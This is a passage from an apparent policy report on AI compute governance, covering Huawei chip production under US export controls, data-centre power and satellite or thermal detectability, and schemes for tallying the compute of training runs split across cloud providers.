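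The main obstacle in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales of HBM in December 2024. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the restriction took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them this year.

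| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but the general picture doesn't depend on them. Half of Huawei's chips use slower memory and were designed for the stage in which a finished model reads a user's prompt. These chips account for roughly 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, so the amount well suited to training is closer to 500,000.

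If Huawei relies only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. Memory should become less of a constraint as Chinese factories expand. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times, so the weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more.

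Manufacturing defects also give Huawei a reason to make weaker chips. The share of dies (pieces of silicon) that work falls exponentially with their area, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI's example assumes that 70% of dies work for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, 18% would work at 665 square millimetres, about the size of each of the two dies in a 910C, and 35% at 400, about the size of each of the two in a 950. Huawei gave up area, and therefore speed, in the 950, probably to get more working chips from each wafer.

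### Power and visibility

Weaker chips need more electricity and more buildings for the same compute, which should make a training run easier to detect. Two of Epoch AI's site estimates allow a rough test. *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and *Google Omaha* covers a site in Nebraska with several generations of TPU. The power figures are for computing equipment and exclude cooling.

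| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Omaha, with its third building | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW |
| Omaha, without it | 88,000 | 158 MW | 1.8 kW |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 | 351 MW | 2.5 kW |
| Omaha, projected for mid-2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 kW |

On current estimates, Huawei uses about 1.8 times as much power as Google for the same compute. Much of the difference comes from Omaha's third building, without which the ratio is less than 1.2. Epoch AI has not confirmed that the building began operating at the end of June, but assumes it did because little construction work remained in mid-May.

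The comparison is also weak because Epoch infers the power from cooling equipment in satellite images and bases its compute estimates partly on assumptions about chip efficiency, which therefore affect the ratio. At Horinger, Epoch also assumes that only about 76% of the rack space is in use. If the 170 MW is what the buildings could supply rather than what the occupied racks draw, the true figure is nearer 1.6 kW. The figure could also be too low, because H100-equivalents reflect a chip's specifications and not the work it does. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C achieved 60% of the H100's performance, whereas its specifications imply 76%.

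Still, the chips' specifications also suggest that Huawei needs more power for the same computing speed. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B at 400 watts and 38% of the H100's speed, or 1.05 kW per H100-equivalent for the chip alone, compared with 0.7 kW for the H100 itself. The size of Huawei's disadvantage at these two sites is uncertain.

The 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw 61 MW at Horinger's ratio and 35 MW at Omaha's. This difference matters little for detection at present, because both are large industrial loads. At the ratios projected for 2028, the same run would draw about 72 MW on Huawei's chips and 13 MW on Google's. It would then be much less conspicuous on Google's faster chips, but about as visible as it is now on Huawei's weaker ones.

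A site's visibility also depends on its surroundings. Patel and colleagues write that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, and that chips rather than electricity limit its AI developers. Another 60 MW would hardly stand out there. Huawei runs the Horinger site itself and uses its own chips, so the purchase records that Heim and Pilz rely on would not show a sale of finished chips either. At the specified speeds, the site could hold anywhere from about 107,000 chips, if all were 910Cs, to 213,000, if all were 910Bs, and an inspector would have to go inside to find out how many there are.

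### How US rules define a controlled chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips by type in October 2022. Its rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips above a set rate. The second condition reflected the belief that slow links would prevent buyers from combining chips for large training runs. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, which it could sell in China.

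The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test from November 2023. It dropped the condition on links and introduced two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from appearing faster just because it uses shorter numbers. An H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of about 15,800. Export Compliance Daily gives the thresholds:

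| TPP | Performance density | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper tier |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Upper tier |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower tier |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower tier |

Both tiers require licences for China. The density test is meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller" chips, in the official words quoted by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023). A chip similar to an H100 might have a TPP of 16,000 on 800 square millimetres of silicon. If its maker cut it into eight separate chips, each would have a TPP of 2,000, far below 4,800, but also an eighth of the area, so its density would still be 20 and the rule would still cover it. To escape the rule, the maker would have to cut it into more than ten pieces, each needing its own memory and links.

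A large chip that is slow for its size can also fall outside the controls. If it has a TPP just under 2,400 and at least 750 square millimetres of silicon, it stays below every threshold, however fast its links to other chips are. Nvidia's H20 is one such chip, and between six and seven of them match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s. Even if all had been H20s, they would have matched about 150,000 H100s, slightly more than the 145,000 needed for a 100-day run of Grok 4's size. Large numbers can therefore offset a limit on each chip, if a buyer can get enough chips and connect them. Several Chinese companies shared the chips delivered in 2024, which made a single large run harder.

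Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that the 2023 rule also left out certain high-end gaming chips. That was a reasonable way to spare ordinary customers, but Pluralis has since shown that such hardware can train a model, so far only a small one.

The US government has changed its policy on sales to China several times since. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025, and in July Nvidia said it would receive them. In December the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for faster chips still face a presumption of denial. The rule also limits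 an exporter's shipments of a product to China to half the number of units it ships to customers in the United States.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this route on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except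 for US-owned companies, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

A combined TPP of 12 million is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could do about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, half a per cent of Grok 4's training compute. Unlike the tests for individual chips, this threshold is no easier to avoid by renting a larger number of slower chips, provided the rule covers those chips.

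### Whether the controls work

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in AI computing. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes that similar worries about Huawei helped persuade the Trump administration to approve H200 sales to China. The reasoning was that if Huawei can supply China anyway, the controls mainly cost Nvidia sales. McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind and that this shows the controls are working. Even under assumptions he considered very aggressive, Huawei's output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

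McGuire's high case for 2025 was 800,000 Huawei chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000, so most analysts had badly underestimated how many it could make. Huawei's share of computing power is still about as small as McGuire predicted, because Nvidia made better chips and more of them. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, which limit how many chips it can make by restricting memory and chip-making equipment, and how fast those chips are by limiting the manufacturing process it can use.

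Patel and colleagues describe how Huawei obtained foreign parts for its AI chips. It bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, and every 910B and 910C that investigators had examined by April 2025 contained TSMC dies. Samsung supplied much of the memory. After the 2024 restriction, a distributor and a design firm kept supplying memory by attaching it to cheap processors, from which Chinese buyers could then remove it. Patel and colleagues conclude that the government should close these gaps. Their evidence also suggests that the manufacturing controls matter, since Huawei would have had little reason to obtain parts this way if Chinese factories could have made them.

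The controls on finished chips have leaked more. AIAIAI.FYI's news item *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that Patel's firm found over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If they were all H100s, that would be about 1.1 million chips, using Epoch's allowance for servers and cooling. That is above Epoch's median estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025 but within its range, and it is more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

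A subtler objection is that the controls help Huawei in the long run. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and every problem they find helps Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI accepts that this could happen but sees only early signs of it, and reports that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Selling them H200s would reduce the pressure to switch, but it would also give them a great deal of compute. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He dismisses China's refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That seems too confident, since Blablová and Rahman note that Beijing had been urging companies to adopt domestic chips.

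On the evidence so far, McGuire and Epoch are right that China has not made up for weaker chips by using more of them, and the manufacturing controls are probably a major reason. But they measure China's share of the world's compute, whereas a compute threshold is a fixed amount. Huawei will make roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents of training-capable chips in 2026, which could in theory complete three training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. The controls may therefore keep Chinese developers behind the frontier for years without preventing them from training models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

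## Where the data centres go and whether they can be found

The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP draw about 40 megawatts, while the largest known AI data centres draw about a gigawatt. An overseer who can find every gigawatt site might still miss smaller ones where a developer could exceed a fixed compute threshold. The number of sites of each size depends largely on where developers can get electricity.

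### Power, permits and neighbours

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Other countries can support a few gigawatt-scale sites, but most of the capacity will probably be in the United States and China.

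Distance from users matters far less. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 km from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write 1,000 words. Developers can therefore build wherever power is easiest to get, which in the United States often means states with plenty of natural gas and light regulation. Epoch AI now covers 96 sites, of which 14 are in Texas and 7 each in Ohio and Virginia. Many stand near major power lines and fibre networks. The largest are:

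| Site | Owner | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

A US request for a grid connection of 200 megawatts or more takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Some developers start with their own gas turbines, as xAI did at the first Colossus, but usually plan to move to the grid later. In October 2025, Epoch knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. A site like that would need something like its own large gas pipeline.

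Turbines and diesel generators need air-quality permits, and neighbours may object to the pollution, the noise or the strain on local supplies. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

### One huge site or several

Scarce power pushes developers to spread data centres across several sites. A utility that builds new lines and power stations for one very large customer may not recover the cost if demand for AI falls, whereas it can replace a smaller customer more easily. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller sites can also use capacity that the grid already has. Epoch AI cites an estimate that new data centres could draw on 76 gigawatts of this capacity if they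 reduced their use for 22 hours a year.

A single site has engineering advantages over several. It has fewer long links that can fail, and it can run any training method, including a future one that needs fast links between all the chips. The developer also deals with only one set of local authorities. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says the 1.8-gigawatt campus it is building in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts.

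So far, single sites have grown fast enough to keep pace with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, but part of that comes from longer runs, so the computing power a run needs grows only about 2.7-fold a year. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete 3.8×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, close to the probable size of the largest runs today.

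This balance changes once runs stop getting longer. They would then need 4.2 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and the largest site would fall behind by a factor of about 1.3 a year. After three years, a frontier run would need two sites of that size.

Power forecasts also show demand growing, though they differ a lot on how much. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that a leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch has also cited a projection of 10 gigawatts. If the record for power capacity at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 10 in 2029, but grid limits may well prevent that.

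### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a developer could run 10 gigawatts of chips as one cluster if no single place could power them. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of capacity that it seldom uses. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates about 2% of what it could in a year. The developer would build a data centre near each plant and join them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. (Two pairs of plants are within about a kilometre of each other, so there would really be 21 locations.)

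The sites would hold about 51,000 NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could complete 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch assumed ordinary data parallelism rather than a low-communication method, which makes this a demanding test of the network. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, that takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
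2. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange has to finish in about 250 milliseconds.
3. Light in fibre covers a kilometre in 5 microseconds, so a trip round the ring takes 24 milliseconds.
4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15×10^15 bits. A link of 6 petabits per second carries them in about 190 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 220.

Linking neighbouring sites at six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, would take about 120 pairs of fibres. Burying the fibre would cost about $53,000 per kilometre and the materials another $6,700, or $290 million in all. Switches would add $120 million. The total of $410 million is under half a per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost a further $150 billion.

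The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch extrapolated from much smaller runs. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would add about 80% to the training time unless the chips kept computing during the exchange. More fibre would help, but it would not reduce the 24 milliseconds of travel time.

Epoch doubts that these particular plants would be available, and it expects permits for fibre across so many states to be complicated. It thinks companies would prefer a single campus and will build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading training this widely. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects networks of sites that each draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. It sees little commercial benefit in using a thousand or more small sites. If Epoch is right, a power shortage alone will not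 drive frontier developers into buildings that are hard to see. The smallest site in the design has about as much power as the world's leading cluster drew in March 2025.

### How outsiders find and measure a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts track data centres from public evidence. They usually start with a lead. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres they noticed while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

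Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The analysts then use the cooling units to estimate power:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives a calculated capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers, as stated in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

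Air-quality permits list a site's backup generators, whose total capacity often matches its peak power, although the largest sites increasingly back up only part of their load. Builders and grid operators sometimes publish power figures too. Analysts settled on 147 megawatts for each building at Stargate Abilene, based on six pieces of evidence that gave totals between 139 and 190.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch believes that 80% of its power estimates are correct to within a factor of 1.4. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, but this is a lenient test because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the comparison figures. Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for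 cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Computing power is harder to estimate because the chips are indoors. Unless a company discloses which chips it uses, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. The type matters, since Amazon gets about a third less computing per watt at New Carlisle than SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2. Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 differ, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents in its directory and 1.5 million in *Trends in AI*.

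Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the project covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December 2026, coverage had reached 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, looks hardest in the United States, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. But Epoch also says that many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute, and that some sites are too obscure for any news report or database to mention. Large data centres can also be hard to recognise. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but shows no obvious cooling fans.

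### Ajman and Colossus

Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch's project wrote the study after examining two sites.

The first was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and in late August the eastern end of the main building was still bare foundation. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had first promised to open the site by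 the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

Ajman also shows how much an analyst depends on knowing where to look. A picture from May 2024, five months before the announcement, contains two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that identifies a future data centre.

At the first Colossus, in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of them 150 megawatts. The author spotted a third substation about the size of that one and inferred that it could supply the same amount, which the utility's statements supported. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the permits xAI had been offered covered only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

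Power estimates for Colossus based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against an expected 300. Those estimates are precise enough to show that the site is one of the largest in the world, but too rough to measure a training run. The Federation of American Scientists also cites Heim and Pilz's 2024 argument that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips.

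A government could afford to search a whole country. The cheapest commercial images cost about $15 per square kilometre, so imaging the 8 million square kilometres of the contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million. Detailed images cost many times more, and someone has to examine them. The federation warns that even very large data centres may look too ordinary to identify without a lead.

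### Heat and electricity

Ordinary satellite images show whether a building exists, and thermal images might also show whether it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because a data centre's chips and cooling run constantly. It would still be hard to tell AI from other computing by satellite.

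Public evidence that data centres can be detected by their heat is limited. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported team of air-quality researchers, looked at one Atlanta data centre using free thermal data from Landsat 8. The team already knew where the data centre was and did not have to find it from the thermal data. Each thermal pixel is about 100 metres across, so a building may fill only a few.

The British company SatVu sells much sharper images, with pixels of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company can show investors when a site begins operating and which substations are under load. It also promises monitoring regardless of the weather, which is hard to believe because thick cloud blocks infrared. SatVu's sample image shows a Bitcoin mine in Texas, and Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came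 from an earlier satellite whose camera later failed. The replacement was launched in March 2026. A Bitcoin mine gives off heat much as an AI data centre does, so thermal images may not distinguish the two.

Electricity records also can't reliably distinguish data centres from other large users. A utility's meters show which customers draw a large load that hardly varies between day and night, but these include Bitcoin mines, refrigerated buildings and some factories as well as data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which was probably an undercount. A 100-kilowatt data centre looks like one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

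More detailed records of power use might help show what a site is doing. Epoch says that power use is fairly predictable during training and fluctuates more when a site is serving users or running experiments. That observation comes from grid planning, and the difference would be harder to see at a site doing several jobs at once. An overseer would also need the utility's cooperation, which a foreign government could block.

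Secret state facilities are the hardest to assess, because an intelligence agency that found one would be unlikely to disclose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use geophysical sensing to look for underground construction and could apply it to data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining aerial and infrared images with records from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, then inspecting suspect sites. Epoch's study of Horinger shows that outsiders can measure a large company site in China, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find or measure a secret government one.

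Chip records at least limit how much compute could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to trace about 78% of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work. If those chips were comparable to H100s and were used together, they could complete several training runs of Grok 4's size in 100 days.

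### One giant site, ten large ones or many small ones

A gigawatt site is very hard to miss. Stargate Abilene covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Construction usually takes around two years, so overseers would normally learn of such a site long before training began there, though xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days. Overseers would know much less about who was using the site and what for. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns, but overseers could not have detected a new tenant from the cooling equipment. Rental agreements are also often secret.

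Ten large sites are somewhat harder to find than one. A frontier run of about 4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, ten equal sites would draw about 100 megawatts each, which is around the size at which Epoch's coverage starts to become less complete. A determined government could probably find most of them, since each would still need a substation, generators and industrial-scale cooling. It could not tell from images that the sites were working on the same run. Epoch's definition of a data centre does not specify whether even buildings a few kilometres apart share a network. New fibre routes might suggest a connection while crews are digging them, but the cables could carry any kind of traffic.

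Small sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that capacity, a data centre usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At about 1 megawatt, its cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at about 100 kilowatts it has no distinctive outward sign.

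Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. They acknowledge that one study doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. The rate of false alarms matters just as much. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of 5 million buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms, several times the number of large data centres in the world.

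Their figure of 10 megawatts is probably lower than Epoch's 100 because the two describe different tasks. An analyst already looking at the right building can recognise a fairly small data centre, but finding the building is harder below 100 megawatts because there are fewer news reports and public documents to go on. On chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 25 megawatts at one site, which is between the two figures, or only 2.5 megawatts at each of ten sites. The visibility of frontier sites is therefore little reason to think that runs at a fixed threshold can be found.

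### A blind test of detection

An experiment could measure how well these methods find data centres. A government would choose a region and compile a confidential list of its data centres from utility, tax and company records. Separate teams would search the region without leads, first with satellite images alone, then with thermal images, permits and electricity records added one at a time. The organisers would count the sites found and missed in each size band, and the false alarms. Bitcoin mines, cold stores and ordinary data centres in the region would make the test realistic.

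Each power band needs enough sites to measure the detection rate reliably. If a team found all 59 sites in a band, the organisers could be 95% confident that its method finds at least 95% of similar sites. The band from 10 to 100 megawatts matters most, because it includes single sites that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run and covers most plans to split a larger run across several sites. A high detection rate in this band would support Heim and Pilz's view that a secret developer could not stay hidden for long. If the teams missed half the sites, governments would have to rely on tracking chips, as Barnett proposes.

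Where a government won't share a list of its data centres, two teams could estimate the number in a region by searching it independently. If one team found 60 sites, the other found 50, and 40 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be about 60 × 50 / 40 = 75 sites. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same kind of site.

A second round should ask the teams which sites belong to the same company, which are running AI, and which are training one model together. Existing studies suggest that the teams would do badly on the last question without records from inside the data centres.

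## Whether the compute of a split run can be added up

Suppose a government has found all ten sites of a split run and wants to know whether together they have passed 10^26 FLOP. It can calculate the total from the model, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, or from the hardware, as chips × speed × utilisation × time. The first calculation is the same wherever the chips are, but usually only the developer knows how many tokens the model has processed. The second needs records from every site, and the sites may belong to different companies.

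| Who measures | From the model | From the hardware | If several companies host the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the parameters and tokens | Has logs of its own jobs | Still sees the total |
| Cloud company | Normally sees neither | Bills for chip-hours | Sees only its own part |
| Inspector | Relies on the developer's declaration | Can count chips and measure power | Has to visit every site and link the parts |

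Chip-hours are the most useful of these records for a split run. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, whether one company supplies them or ten. Chip-hours don't show how efficiently the chips worked, but they set an upper limit on the compute, since no chip exceeds its top speed. For 70 million H100-hours the limit is 2.5×10^26 FLOP. The limits for separate sites add up to a limit for the whole run, though it is hard to know which chip-hours belong to that run. The developer can't lower the total by disguising the work the chips did.

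### Staying under the limit

US banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by spreading larger sums over several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warned that AI developers might do the same with compute. They also report that regulators did not enforce the banking rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported far more, and their customers became more evasive.

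A developer can split a run in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, it trains the model for ten days with one cloud company, then moves the half-trained model to the next and continues. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes this as the most straightforward method, since the training itself hardly changes. A model suited to 10^26 FLOP of training has about 900 billion parameters. Together with the optimiser's running averages, these take up 11 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can move in under three hours. Splitting a run in sequence therefore requires no advance in distributed training, and it creates almost no traffic between companies that could reveal the split.

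In a parallel split, several companies host copies of the model that merge their changes as they train. Seferis and Fist would look for the traffic between the copies, using an alarm threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. For the same model, with DeepSeek-V3's largest batch size and 16-bit gradients, each copy would ordinarily send about 530 petabytes over the run. If the copies merged every 500 steps and sent 4 bits per parameter, each would send about 265 terabytes. A threshold a thousand times below ordinary traffic would miss this, but one ten thousand times below would catch it. However, 265 terabytes over 100 days averages only 245 megabits per second, which a customer could also reach by streaming video or backing up files.

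Seferis and Fist replied that a job that looks like training should send almost no data to the outside world, so any large transfer from one is suspicious. They also doubted that low-communication training would work at scale, because the largest experiments they cited had a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument. They acknowledged that their traffic test would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently, for instance as separate experts that the developer joins at the end. A regulator could cover that case by adding up the compute of all a customer's jobs, whether or not the jobs exchange data.

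### Pooling customers' records

Adding up a customer's jobs requires knowing who the customer is. Egan and Heim propose a scheme modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. A cloud company would verify the names of a business, its directors and its ultimate owners before renting it more than a set amount of compute. The company would measure use from the chip-hours it already bills for, without looking at the customer's code or data. It might warn the customer at 50% and 80% of the limit, and would cut off access at the limit if the customer had not passed the checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also letting regulators inspect the identity records and usage logs.

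One cloud company can add up a run's compute across all its own sites. For runs that involve several companies, Seferis and Fist would have each company report large jobs to a central body, under a customer identifier instead of a name. The reporting limit has to be far below the legal threshold, and they suggest 10^24 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26. If ten cloud companies each left just under 10^24 FLOP unreported, the hidden total would still be less than 10^25. To hide a full run, a developer would need more than a hundred companies, or many false identities. But each part would need only about 290 H100s for 100 days, which much smaller cloud companies than the handful that can host a frontier run could supply, so the scheme would have to include them too.

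Competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell one another about customers. Egan and Heim think this restriction is manageable, because US authorities have already said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns. A cryptographic method called private set intersection could also help, by letting two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the rest.

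False identities are harder to deal with. A developer could rent through shell companies, and the sum is right only if somebody links them to the same owner. If one cloud company rents chips from another and rents them on to a developer, a careless central body could also count the same hours twice or attribute them to the wrong customer. Cloud companies in countries outside the scheme would not report at all.

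Seferis and Fist add a limit on speed, low enough that a developer staying under it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. By then, they reason, the model would be behind the frontier. For a 10^26 FLOP run, this means flagging any customer with more than about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. They consider unnecessary inspections a minor drawback, since few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable for frontier runs, but many more companies could afford 2,600 H100s, which cost about $80 million a year at $3.50 an hour each. Most of those companies may only be serving users. Seferis and Fist base their case on assumptions about what cloud companies can record, and have not tried the method on real runs or billing data.

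### Telling training from other work

A regulator could make fewer inspections by identifying which jobs are training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests combining billing data and technical measurements with customers' statements about what they are running. It cautions that results from earlier studies may not carry over to frontier AI in a working data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the same task as unsolved when customers add noise to their activity or split it between accounts.

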